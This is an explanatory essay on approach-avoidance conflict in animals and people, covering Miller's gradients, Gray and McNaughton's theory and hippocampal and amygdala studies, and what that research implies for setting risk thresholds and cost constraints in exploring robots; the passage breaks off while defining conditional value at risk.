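# What approach-avoidance conflict research implies for setting risk thresholds in exploring agents

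## What approach-avoidance conflict and risk thresholds are

An approach-avoidance conflict is a situation in which the same place or act promises reward and threatens harm. A hungry mouse at the edge of an open, brightly lit area faces one because there may be food out there, but there may also be a predator. A robot at the door of an unmapped room faces a similar conflict. Entering may let it find an object it has to fetch or fill a gap in its map, but the room may also contain a staircase it could fall down. If they stay out, the mouse goes hungry and the robot learns nothing. Both need a way to decide how much risk of harm to accept for the possible reward, and when to accept more or less. Psychologists have studied how animals make this decision since the 1930s. For a learning robot, an engineer has to specify the answer in advance, as a number or a procedure.

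Novelty alone can both attract and repel an animal, so the conflict can arise without food. *The exploratory behaviour of rats in the hole-board apparatus* points out that entering an unfamiliar place can lead an animal to food, shelter or mates but also raises its risk of meeting a predator. This version of the conflict is closer to the robot's situation, because the robot often enters a room only to find out what is in it.

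### Lewin's conflict and Miller's gradients

The concept of approach-avoidance conflict comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In his field theory, which *When Significant Others Turn into Ambivalent Others* summarises, a person moves through a "life space" whose objects attract or repel them. *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology* lists four types of conflict between these forces: approach-approach (two attractive options), avoidance-avoidance (two repellent ones), approach-avoidance, and a double form in which each of two alternatives both attracts and repels. Approach-avoidance differs from the other types because both forces come from a single object, so every step towards the good thing is also a step towards the bad one.

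Neal Miller, an experimental psychologist at Yale, made approach-avoidance conflict measurable. In an experiment described in *Neal E. Miller* (Coons, 2014), he trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the goal. On later trials the rats ran part of the way and stopped. They stopped farther from the food when the shock had been stronger.

Miller explained this in 1944 with two gradients. The tendency to approach a goal grows as the animal nears it, but the tendency to avoid it grows faster. Approach is stronger until the animal gets close to the goal, and the animal stops at the point where the two tendencies are equal.

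Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *d* be the rat's distance from the food in metres, the strength of approach 6 − *d*, and the strength of avoidance 10 − 3*d* (or zero, where that would be negative). At 4 metres approach is 2 and avoidance is 0, so the rat advances. At 1 metre approach is 5 and avoidance is 7, so it backs away. The two are equal at 2 metres. More hunger lifts the whole approach line, and a stronger shock lifts the whole avoidance line:

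| Condition | Approach | Avoidance | Rat stops at | Avoidance at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 − *d* | 10 − 3*d* | 2 m | 4 |
| Hungrier rat | 8 − *d* | 10 − 3*d* | 1 m | 7 |
| Stronger shock | 6 − *d* | 12 − 3*d* | 3 m | 3 |
| Weaker shock | 6 − *d* | 8 − 3*d* | 1 m | 5 |

If approach at distance *d* from the food is *A* − *ad* and avoidance is *V* − *vd*, the rat stops at a distance of (*V* − *A*)/(*v* − *a*). Once hunger raises *A* to *V*, the rat goes all the way to the food. When the slopes are nearly equal, a little extra hunger moves the stopping point a long way. If approach were the steeper line, the rat would not settle where the lines cross, because any small step toward the food would make it run in and any small step away would make it leave.

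The last two columns matter to anyone who wants to copy an animal's caution. A hungrier rat and a less threatened rat both stop at 1 metre, so an observer who records only the distance cannot tell whether hunger or threat has changed. The rat also has no fixed level of fear that it refuses to exceed. It stops at a fear level of 4, 7, 3 or 5, depending on the circumstances. Coons notes that, oddly, either more hunger or less threat brings the animal closer but leaves it more anxious where it stops.

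Miller postulated that avoidance gradients are steeper than approach gradients, but experimental support for this is mixed. Gradients can take almost any steepness depending on how an experimenter sets up the conflict. The model is still used. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* applies it to players who move continuously around one another and are expected to hover around the point where the gradients cross.

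In Miller's alley the shock was at the food, so moving closer changed the rat's fear but not its chance of being shocked where it stood. Many real dangers do increase as one gets closer. *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* describes a task of that kind, modelled on the arcade game Pac-Man. A player moves along a corridor towards a ghost, collecting up to five dots on the way, and the ghost becomes more likely to attack as the player gets closer. A player who is caught loses one of three lives and all the points from that trial. Similarly, a robot is in more danger as it approaches a stairwell, but not as it approaches a door that may hide one.

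### The classic conflict tests

A conflict test is a laboratory task that pits reward or curiosity against threat and measures how the subject balances them. Much of the work with these tests has been screening drugs for anxiety. Four conflict tests recur in the literature.

In the Geller-Seifter test, a rat presses a lever for food. In the version that *Imepitoin Shows Benzodiazepine-Like Effects in Models of Anxiety* describes, a red light marks periods when food comes more often but with a mild foot shock, and the experimenter counts how many times the rat still presses the lever.

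In the Vogel test, which dates from 1971, a rodent that has gone without water receives shocks when it drinks. According to *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females in Rodent Tests*, benzodiazepines (a class of anxiety-reducing drugs) increase the number of punished drinks.

The elevated plus maze is a cross-shaped platform, typically 50 centimetres above the floor, with two walled arms and two open ones. It does not use shocks. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* explains that experimenters compare how long an animal spends in each kind of arm and how often it enters each.

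The open field is a bare box whose exposed centre rodents tend to avoid. In the novel-object version in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, mice spent ten minutes in the empty box and returned a day later to find a black pine cone in the middle. Because the mice were already familiar with the box, the experimenters could measure their approach to and avoidance of the new object.

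The Geller-Seifter and Vogel tests rely on a learned threat, while the maze and the open field rely on an innate one. None of the four measures caution alone. In *To Approach or Avoid*, La-Vu, Tobias and colleagues (2020) note that an animal's performance also changes with factors such as hunger, time of day, housing and familiarity with the experimenter. Researchers still dispute whether the tests measure anxiety at all.

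### Reinforcement learning in a body that can break

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. Psychologists use the same mathematics to describe how people and animals learn about threat, and *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) sets out the vocabulary. The learner, called an *agent*, is always in some *state*, such as "at the door, battery half full". It takes an *action*, such as rolling forward, and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better outcomes and can be negative. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. *Exploration* means taking actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know well. Without it, an agent would repeat the first thing that worked and never find anything better.

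The simplest learning rule keeps an estimate *Q* of how good an action is in a given state and corrects it after each try:

new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (outcome − old *Q*)

The learning rate α determines how much one experience changes the estimate. Suppose a robot's estimate for rolling forward at the top of a staircase starts at *Q* = 0. A fall counts as −1, and α is 0.3, a value that Yamamori and Robinson use in a simulation of their own. The estimate is −0.3 after one fall, −0.51 after two and −0.66 after three. Three falls do no harm in a video game, but a physical robot may break in the first one, and under this rule it can learn that the staircase is bad only by falling.

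A model-based agent predicts what each action will lead to, so it can avoid falling down a staircase even if it has never fallen, but only if its model covers staircases. That knowledge often comes from simulation. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) observe in *OopsieVerse* that most robot simulators do not measure damage, so a policy can complete every task in simulation by means that would wreck a real robot or kitchen.

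Another approach is to intervene while the robot learns. *SafeExplorer* (2026) pairs the learning policy with a recovery controller meant to keep the robot from falling. The method reduced falls during training, but only for simulated robots. It also depends on a hand-designed safe region and a controller that sometimes fails.

### Hazard, cost, threshold and uncertainty

A *hazard* is the probability of harm per visit or per unit of time. It depends on the room and the robot's body, not on how well the robot estimates it.

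A *cost* is a signal of harm that the designer records separately from reward. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning, has costs for hitting obstacles, exceeding a speed limit, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving the permitted area. Some of these costs are all-or-nothing, and others grow with the size of the violation. Balaji and colleagues base their costs on physical damage. Every part of the robot and every object starts with a health of 100. A part loses health only when a mechanical load exceeds its limit, and the loss is proportional to the excess. The robot's health is that of its most damaged part.

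A *risk threshold* is the level of estimated risk above which an agent will not take an action. With a threshold of 1 in 100 per entry, a robot enters a room if it estimates the hazard at 1 in 200 and stays out if it estimates 1 in 50. The unit matters because a robot that enters the 1-in-200 room a hundred times has about a 39% chance of being harmed at least once. Engineers usually place the limit on cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents safe reinforcement learning as reward maximisation subject to hard constraints and cost budgets. The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which caps expected cost, while conditional value at risk measures the average of the worst outcomes.

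A fixed threshold caps risk regardless of the reward, whereas Miller's crossing point depends on a trade-off between approach and avoidance. A robot with a fixed threshold of 1 in 100 still refuses the 1-in-50 room if the reward behind the door doubles. Miller's rat, given more reason to approach, moves closer and tolerates more fear. A designer who wants animal-like behaviour from a threshold therefore has to let it change with the reward.

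The threshold also applies to an estimate, and estimates can be uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance that no data would remove. Even if the robot knew the hazard was exactly 1 in 100, it could not know whether the next entry would be the bad one. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, such as not knowing whether the hazard is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The boundary between the two depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, a robot's slips may look random until it has a sensor for wet floors.

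More data helps the robot at the door only if the data carry information about the room. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places. All the data come from the first, where outcomes are coin flips that reveal nothing about a hidden fact. In the second, the outcome depends entirely on that fact. Young proves that no amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation in the second removes all of it. A robot could likewise patrol a corridor for a year and learn nothing about a room whose dangers leave no trace outside. To learn about those dangers, it would have to enter the room or at least look in.

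### A number, a rule or an architecture

A designer who turns to animals for help could borrow three different things, and discussions of "animal-inspired" caution easily run them together.

A *number* would be a level of risk that some animal accepts. Animals do have measurable limits, but the limits vary. In *Evaluation of behavioural selection processes in conflict scenarios*, experimenters raised the shock on the way to a reward step by step until each of ten mice gave up. The highest intensity was 0.4 milliamps for two mice, 0.8 for six and 1.0 for the remaining two. The limits varied by a factor of 2.5 in a single apparatus, and the experimenters expressed each shock relative to the individual mouse's maximum. There is also no way to convert the current applied to a mouse's feet into the chance of a cracked gearbox. The stakes differ as well, since a mouse can't replace a leg the way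 a machine's owner can replace a broken part.

A *rule* would set how the threshold changes with something else, such as hunger, distance or recent harm. Rules are easier than numbers to apply to a different kind of agent because they don't have to depend on particular units. "Accept more risk as the battery runs down" makes sense for a robot even if nobody knows what level of hunger in a mouse corresponds to half a charge. Rules still need evidence, and even the effects of obvious ones can be hard to detect in a small experiment. Sierra, Ramirez‐Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *A Selective Cortico‐Limbic Network Organizes Behavior During Reward Seeking Under Threat*, trained rats to step off a safe platform and cross a grid that had given them shocks to reach a bottle of saccharin solution. Thirsty rats tended to step down sooner than sated ones, as Miller's model predicts, but with six animals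 in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

An *architecture* is a division of the agent's job among parts. One architecture separates learning about threats from learning about rewards. Another includes a separate mechanism that stops the agent when threat and reward conflict and makes it gather information before it commits, which is the role of the behavioural inhibition system in Gray and McNaughton's theory of anxiety. Sierra and colleagues found that when they temporarily silenced the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, thirsty rats stepped down much sooner but stretched out to inspect the grid and drew back about as often as before. Inspection and commitment therefore seem at least partly separable in the rat. A designer could copy that separation and still choose every number in the system from engineering data.

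The designer has to judge the number, the rule and the architecture separately, because evidence for borrowing one does little to support borrowing the others. Sierra and colleagues' finding about the prelimbic cortex does not show what a robot's threshold should be, and the ten mice's limits do not show how a threshold should change as a battery drains.

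## How animals settle a conflict between a goal and a threat

The psychologists Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton proposed that a separate mechanism halts an agent and makes it look before it commits. Gray introduced the first version of the theory in the 1980s, and the two later revised it together. In their theory, different brain systems control leaving a dangerous place and entering one. A robot designer might want the same division, because a robot that reliably backs away from a ledge may still be bad at deciding whether to enter a room with a ledge in it.

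### Leaving danger and entering it

Gray and McNaughton distinguish fear from anxiety by the direction of movement. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors and anxiety* explains that fear gets an animal out of danger or makes it respond to a present threat, for instance by freezing. Anxiety limits whether the animal enters a place where there might be a threat. For example, a rat running from a cat is afraid, while a rat that hesitates to go for food across a yard where it once met a cat is anxious.

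*Differentiating anxiety from fear* describes different triggers for the two systems. The fear system responds to clearly negative things that the animal only has to avoid or escape, and it produces fight, flight or freezing. The behavioural inhibition system responds to conflicts between goals, including a choice between two attractive options. It also responds to anything new or ambiguous, so an unmapped room would trigger it even without a visible hazard.

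When a hungry rat sees food in the middle of open ground, its behavioural inhibition system detects the conflict and halts whatever the rat is doing. The system then makes the rat more attentive and starts risk assessment, in which the rat stretches forward, sniffs, looks around and draws on memories of similar places. It also gives extra weight to signs of harm. *Towards a neuroscience-based theory of personality* describes the brain structures that Gray and McNaughton hold responsible as a negatively weighted comparator, which usually favours the less risky option. The theory does not specify how much extra weight harm should get.

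Much of the original evidence came from drugs. According to Bryant and Barker (2020), in *Arbitration of Approach-Avoidance Conflict by Ventral Hippocampus*, Gray started from the observation that anxiety-reducing drugs and hippocampal damage change behaviour in conflict tests in similar ways. Escape behaviour is different. *The reinforcement sensitivity theory affects questionnaire (RST-AQ)* notes that fear responds to drugs that reduce panic but not to drugs that reduce only anxiety. If one system controlled both entering a risky place and fleeing it, a drug that changed one behaviour should also change the other. A drug that makes a rat readier to enter but no slower to flee therefore suggests two systems. The similar effect of hippocampal damage suggests that the system controlling entry is in the hippocampus.

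This argument is partly circular. Bach (2015) points out in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* that researchers often regard a conflict test as a test of anxiety because anxiety-reducing drugs change what animals do in it. That weakens the case for calling the behaviour "anxiety", but a difference in how drugs affect entering and leaving would be informative whatever the behaviour is called. The distinction has less support in humans. *Towards a neuroscience-based theory of personality* describes the human tests as at an early stage, with mixed results.

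### The ventral hippocampus

The hippocampus is better known for its role in memory and navigation, which for a time counted against Gray's theory. Researchers later found that its parts differ in function. Bryant and Barker attribute spatial memory largely to the dorsal part and emotional behaviour to the ventral part, which corresponds to the anterior hippocampus in humans. Animals with ventral damage seem to disregard signs of danger. Oscillations in the ventral hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex also become more synchronized when an animal is in a place that provokes anxiety. When experimenters inhibited the connection between the two regions, animals went farther into the open arms of the elevated plus maze.

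However, Bryant and Barker review evidence that some outputs of the ventral hippocampus suppress approach and others promote it. They also point out that an animal sometimes has to act to avoid harm, so a system that only stops behaviour would not always protect it. Similarly, for a robot halfway across a road, halting to assess the risk is worse than continuing.

Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022) tested two of these outputs separately in *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*. Both run from the ventral hippocampus to the lateral septum, which sends inhibitory connections to motivational centres, but one starts in a part called vCA3 and the other in vCA1. Rats learned that one set of cues in a maze meant sugar, another meant a mild foot shock and a third meant nothing. In the conflict test, one arm of the maze had both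 the sugar and shock cues, and another had the neutral cues.

Control rats divided their time about evenly between the conflict arm and the neutral arm. Rats with the vCA3 pathway silenced spent far longer in the conflict arm and retreated from it less often. Silencing the vCA1 pathway made rats spend more time in both arms. Neither treatment changed the rats' preference for the sugar cues alone or their avoidance of the shock cues alone. The vCA3 pathway therefore seems to affect what a rat does when the two cues occur together, rather than how well it remembers either one.

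In earlier work, silencing all of vCA1 had made rats avoid conflict cues, so Yeates and colleagues expected its pathway to the septum to promote approach. Instead, silencing the pathway made rats approach more in the maze, although they took longer to bite food in an unfamiliar place. A designer who reduced these results to one adjustable level of inhibition would lose most of what the experiment found.

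### The same conflict in people

Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014), in *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, turned the rodent tests into a computer game. Players collected tokens on a grid while a predator slept in one corner. If it woke and caught them, they lost every token from that round. The opposite corner was safe. Each of the three predators had a different chance of catching the player (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8), which players had to learn from experience.

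In three experiments with 68 healthy volunteers in all, players behaved more cautiously when the threat was higher. The difference grew during a round, as they accumulated tokens they could lose. On many measures, though, they came to treat the medium and high threats almost alike, and Bach and colleagues note that standard theories of reward maximisation do not predict this. Brain scans in one experiment showed that activity in the left anterior hippocampus rose with the threat level but did not vary with how far players moved or how much time they spent in the safe corner.

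Bach and colleagues tested whether the hippocampus affects this behaviour by comparing seven epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage to 12 healthy people. The patients spent less time in safety, and when the predator woke, it caught them 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the healthy group. The patients' average earnings were lower (2.1 against 3.1), but the difference was not statistically significant because they had collected many more tokens before the predator woke.

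The patients' estimates of the predators' danger did not differ overall from those of the healthy group. They seem to have known about the danger but let it influence them less, much like the rats with a silenced vCA3 pathway. The group was small, all the patients took medication that might reduce anxiety, and Bach and colleagues could not rule out subtle damage to the amygdala. The penalty for recklessness was also light, because a caught player started the next round intact.

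In Gray's theory, the hippocampus may detect conflict, inhibit behaviour and start the search for information. The predator game mixes these roles together. Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, tried to separate them with a gamble that let people pay for information before deciding. Each gamble showed between two and twelve tokens, and one of twelve possible sites might hide a bomb. The background colour indicated the probability that a bomb was present. A player who accepted the gamble won 10 pence per token, or lost 120 pence if the bomb was under one of the tokens. Rejecting cost nothing. Players could also explore, paying 20 pence to check half of the tokens for the bomb before accepting or rejecting.

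Suppose there are twelve tokens and an even chance of a bomb. Accepting wins or loses 120 pence with equal probability, so its average value is zero, the same as rejecting. A player who explores finds the bomb a quarter of the time and then rejects. If exploring reveals no bomb, the chance of one falls to one in three, and accepting is worth 40 pence on average. Since this happens three quarters of the time, exploring is worth 30 pence on average, or 10 pence after the 20-pence fee. More generally, exploring beats accepting outright when the chance of hitting the bomb is above one in three. Below that, the losses that exploring prevents are worth less than the fee.

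Loh and colleagues scanned 20 people as they made choices. The lower part of the anterior hippocampus was more active when people rejected a gamble, and the size of this increase varied with their anxiety scores. Activity in the upper part reflected the value of the options, more strongly when there was a threat of loss than in a version where a wrong guess carried no penalty. The researchers concluded that the anterior hippocampus contributes to avoidance and to monitoring choices, which makes its link to information seeking less certain. The scans also cannot show that the activity caused the choices, and the researchers excluded volunteers who never explored.

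### The amygdala and the robot predator

The amygdala has a larger role when the threat is visible and attacking. June-Seek Choi and Jeansok Kim studied this in *Amygdala regulates risk of predation in rats foraging* (2010), using a Lego robot about twice the size of a rat. According to the University of Washington's *Neuroscience of instinct* (2010), hungry rats left a nest to fetch a food pellet, and when they got near the pellet, the robot surged forward about 9 inches (23 centimetres) and snapped its jaws. The rats fled, froze briefly, paced about in the nest and then came out again slowly. Most learned that they could safely take a pellet 10 inches (25 centimetres) from the nest, but none got the one about 30 inches (76 centimetres) away, close to the robot.

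Choi and Kim then lowered and raised activity in the amygdala. Rats with a damaged or chemically silenced amygdala ran straight for food near the robot and barely flinched when it lunged. Rats given a drug that increased amygdala activity would not come out even for a pellet at a safe distance. Because caution fell in one case and rose in the other, the amygdala probably does more than let the rats notice the robot.

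Kim suggested that the rats judge whether their path might cross the robot's, and don't try for the food if it might. That would be a risk threshold close to zero. But all the rats were hungry, so the distances alone cannot show whether they had a fixed limit or were trading risk against food as in Miller's model. A later experiment suggests that rats do not simply refuse to try. In *‘Fearful-place’ coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, four rats always got the pellet when there was no robot and succeeded on only 3.6% of attempts when there was one, but they kept approaching, taking about twice as long on the way out.

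The amygdala's role is still disputed. It might simply signal threat and so trigger defence, but *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision* argues that recordings from its basolateral part during the robot task do not fit that account. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, report evidence more favourable to it. Their rats chose between a preferred feeding place and a standard one, and shifted to the safer option under threat. Basolateral neurons responded mainly to the predator, whereas neurons in the prelimbic cortex reflected the reward, the threat and what the rat was doing.

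Kim, Kim and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Amygdaloid And Non-amygdaloid Fear Both Influence Avoidance Of Risky Foraging* that rats' avoidance of risky foraging depends only partly on amygdala signals. The amygdala also affects more than withdrawal. In *The central amygdala modulates distinctive conflict-like behaviors in a naturalistic foraging task*, Kimm, Kim and Choi (2023) found that rats with a damaged central amygdala hid less, but also stretched out less and made fewer diagonal approaches to the robot. Stretching out is a standard sign of risk assessment, which Gray and McNaughton assign to the behavioural inhibition system. The two systems are therefore less clearly separated in the brain than in the theory.

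### Restraint after a learned threat

Two rat studies from 2026 trace part of the mechanism that holds an animal back when it remembers a danger. In *Top-down corticostriatal control of adaptive restraint during motivational conflict* (Illescas-Huerta, Hernández-Ortiz and Sotres-Bayon, 2026), rats crossed a grid to get food. A light meant food was available, and a noise meant the grid might give a shock. The final test had no shocks, so any hesitation had to come from memory. When the researchers silenced the prelimbic cortex, the rats behaved almost as if they had not heard the noise. From the first conflict trial, they froze less, did less risk assessment and reached the food sooner.

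Rats with a silenced prelimbic cortex still remembered the danger. In separate tests, they froze at a tone that predicted shock, and they still pressed a lever for food. Silencing the front part of the nucleus accumbens core, a region that helps turn motivation into action, had a similar but milder effect. Silencing the back part made rats slower to seek food with or without a threat, and 40% of them failed to cross within three minutes. The connection from the prelimbic cortex to the front part was necessary for restraint under learned threats but not under innate ones, which animals avoid without learning. A mechanism for remembered danger may therefore do nothing about innate threats.

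Sierra and colleagues silenced eight regions one at a time in their platform task. The posterior insular cortex, like the prelimbic cortex, restrained approach. Silencing the basolateral amygdala reduced avoidance more broadly, even in rats that were not thirsty and so had little reason to step down. Silencing the nucleus accumbens fragmented approach. Silencing any of the other four regions, which included the infralimbic and lateral orbitofrontal cortices, had no detectable effect on the conflict. Many regions that process value or threat may be unnecessary for settling a particular conflict, though they might be necessary in a different task.

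Silencing the prelimbic cortex left inspection about as frequent as before in Sierra and colleagues' task but reduced it in Illescas-Huerta and colleagues' task. The studies used different cues, layouts and measures of risk assessment, and any of these could explain the different results. How separate inspection and commitment are in rats therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Turning back from the ghost

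*Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* reports recordings from inside the brains of 20 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, as they played the Pac-Man game. Slow oscillations called theta waves were strong in the hippocampus, amygdala, orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex as players moved towards the ghost, and weakened after they turned back. On trials without a ghost, theta was no stronger on the way out than on the way back, so movement towards a reward alone does not explain the effect. Theta waves in these regions also became more synchronised with those in the lateral prefrontal cortex during approach, and players advanced for longer when the synchrony was greater.

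The study also used the point where players turned back to measure how much risk they accepted, because an attack was more likely closer to the ghost. In a separate online sample of 191 people, players turned back on average when the ghost was about 17% of the corridor's length away, and they left about one dot in five uncollected. Individuals varied a good deal. Players also went closer when the last dot was large than when it was small, so they took more risk for a larger reward.

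### When hesitation pays

Gray and McNaughton explain hesitation as time for gathering information. Bach (2015) suggests that waiting can be worthwhile even if the animal learns nothing, because the danger may pass before the reward disappears. A predator may notice food that its prey wants, wait nearby and then lose interest. If the food is still there, prey that arrives late gets it at less risk.

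In simplified notation, let *t* be the time between the reward's appearance and the animal's arrival, *G* the value of the reward and *L* the size of the possible loss. Let *g*(*t*) be the probability that the reward is still there and *h*(*t*) the probability of harm on arrival. The animal should choose the *t* that maximises

expected value = *G* × *g*(*t*) − *L* × *h*(*t*)

If the probability of harm is constant, waiting only gives the reward time to disappear, so the animal should go at once or not at all. If the probability starts high and fades faster than the reward, there can be a best moment to arrive. Bach proves that such a moment exists when the expected loss at first falls faster than the expected gain and later falls more slowly. A somewhat larger loss or probability of harm makes the best moment later.

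In an example with invented numbers, *G* is 1 and *L* is 2. The reward fades at a rate of 0.1 per second, so *g*(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*). The threat starts at a probability of 0.5 and fades at 0.5 per second, so *h*(*t*) = 0.5 × e^(−0.5*t*). Going immediately has an expected value of zero, while arriving at the best time, after about 4.0 seconds, has an expected value of about 0.54. If the possible loss doubles to 4, the best time becomes about 5.8 seconds. If the loss is only 0.3, the animal should go immediately, because waiting would reduce the expected reward by more than it would reduce the expected harm. If the threat faded more slowly than the reward, the animal should either go immediately or stay away.

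Bach tested the idea on people with another predator game. Tokens disappeared after 1.25 seconds on average, and the predator was equally likely to wake at any moment, so waiting did not make the trip safer. Players still waited longer when the predator was more dangerous and when they had more tokens to lose. They had nothing to learn by waiting, and they could decide before the token appeared whether to go, so neither information gathering nor a difficult decision explains the delay. Bach proposes that people brought expectations from environments in which threat and reward appear together. The model reproduced the general trend in the delays, but Bach acknowledges that this fit does not prove players had those expectations.

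In one version, Bach replaced the predator with a lever and "static interference". Players still waited longer when more was at stake, although their average delay fell from 576 to 501 milliseconds. In a follow-up, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, Bach (2016) found that people adjust their hesitation to the consequences they experience. This suggests that hesitation is more a learned choice than a Pavlovian reflex, which would slow people down whatever the action earned.

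Hesitation was optimal under the expectations Bach attributes to the players, but in the game they were playing it only lost them tokens. A designer who builds the same hesitation into a robot could repeat the mistake. A robot that waits outside a room with an open stairwell gains nothing from the delay itself, because the stairwell will be just as dangerous in ten seconds. Waiting helps if the hazard is a forklift that will soon drive away, or if the robot uses the time to look. The robot at the stairwell therefore needs a sensor and an incentive to use it, while the robot near the forklift needs an estimate of how quickly the danger will pass.

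### From brain regions to a robot's design

The anatomy gives reasonable support for an architecture that estimates threat separately and then weighs it against the goal. In experiments by Yeates and colleagues and by Illescas-Huerta and colleagues, silencing a pathway or region changed what rats did in a conflict but left their responses to threat or reward alone largely intact. That would be hard to explain if the brain stored only one combined value for each place. An engineer could use separate components to estimate harm, estimate reward and compare the two, then check which of the three was at fault when a robot took a bad risk. The separation in the brain is only partial, though, since prelimbic neurons carry information about both reward and threat.

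The same experiments show that a treatment makes an animal more or less cautious, but the size of the change depends on the dose, the task and the animal's hunger. They do not establish what level of risk to accept.

These findings also do not identify a single algorithm. The rat at the edge of the grid could be running any of three programs. The first subtracts a weighted threat from the reward and enters if the result is positive. The second enters whenever the estimated risk is below a fixed threshold. The third always enters, but only after a pause that lengthens with the threat. Damage could make the rat enter sooner under any of them, by lowering the weight, raising the threshold or shortening the pause, so a faster entry does not show which program the rat was running. Varying the reward can rule out a fixed threshold, as it did for the Pac-Man players, but many other rules would still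 fit their behaviour, including a threshold that rises with the reward and a weighted sum with any of a wide range of weights.

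## Choosing what the threshold limits

The Pac-Man players' choices fit many rules, so a designer who wants to copy animal caution still has to choose one, starting with what the threshold should limit. A risk limit of 0.02 could mean a 2% chance of damage each time a robot enters a room, a 2% chance of any damage during a day's work, or an average of 0.02 accidents a day. A robot can stay within one of these limits while exceeding another.

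Suppose a robot receives a reward of *v* = 10 for entering a room, loses *L* = 1,000 if it is damaged there, and has probability *p* of being damaged. It receives nothing for staying out. If it enters, its total is 10 without damage and 10 − 1,000 = −990 with damage.

### Expected cost

Entering yields an average reward of *v* − *pL*, so a robot that maximises its average reward enters whenever *p* is below *v*/*L* = 0.01. Under this rule, a large enough reward can outweigh any harm.

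A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps harm in a separate account. The designer looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γ^*t* *r*_*t*] subject to E[Σ γ^*t* *c*_*t*] ≤ *b*

Here *r*_*t* and *c*_*t* are the reward and cost at step *t*, E is the average over possible runs, *b* is the budget, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. If each accident has a cost of 1, nothing is discounted and the budget is 0.1 for a day of 20 rooms, the robot may enter all 20 if each has a hazard of 0.005. It could also use half the budget on one valuable room with a hazard of 0.05 and spread the rest over the other 19.

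Expected costs are convenient because they add up from step to step. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a designer who knows how the robot's actions change the world can solve the problem as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation. Counting harm separately from reward is also attractive for modelling living things. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, suggest that an animal may trade some harms against reward but should treat others, such as severe tissue damage, as limits it does not cross.

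A limit on average cost can treat frequent small losses and rare large ones alike. A robot that has one accident on one day in ten and a robot that has ten accidents on one day in a hundred both average 0.1 accidents a day. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car's average behaviour is not to crash. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a limit "soft" because single runs can exceed it as long as the average does not. But a budget of zero is a hard limit if costs are never negative, because any accident with a positive probability would push the average above zero.

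Discounting can also weaken the limit. With γ = 0.99, an accident 100 steps away counts as 0.37 of an accident. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) drops discounting from its chance constraints because in many engineering problems a future threat matters as much as a present one. A designer who reuses the reward's discount factor for cost allows the robot more accidents late in a run.

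### The probability of any violation

A chance constraint limits how likely the robot is to do something unsafe at all:

P(the robot enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ

For harm that comes in degrees, the designer can instead limit the probability that total cost exceeds some level *d*. In the example, a limit of δ = 0.02 per room allows the robot into a room with *p* = 0.015, where the average outcome is 10 − 15 = −5. If the designer has counted damage as a cost but not in the reward, the robot will go in, staying within its safety limit but losing money on average.

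Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. They are less suitable when severity varies, because a 2% limit on losses above 500 counts a loss of 600 the same as a loss of 60,000. They are also harder to compute with, because whether a run breaks the limit depends on everything that happened in it, and blending two policies that meet the limit may produce one that doesn't. Lu and Yi partly avoid this problem by adding the remaining allowance to the robot's state, which lets them calculate the probability of a violation one step at a time. Their guarantee still depends on the planner being able to solve the resulting problem.

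An expected-cost budget can stand in for a chance constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) proves this from the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. The two are close for twenty independent visits with a 0.005 chance of an accident on each, which give 0.1 expected accidents and a 9.5% chance of at least one. If the chance per visit is 0.05, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one is 64%, so the budget is much stricter than it needs to be.

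### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate of the same name.) Let *Z* be the total reward, and let the value at risk, VaR_α(*Z*), be the level that *Z* falls to or below with probability α. If *Z* varies continuously,

CVaR_α(*Z*) = E[*Z* | *Z* ≤ VaR_α(*Z*)]

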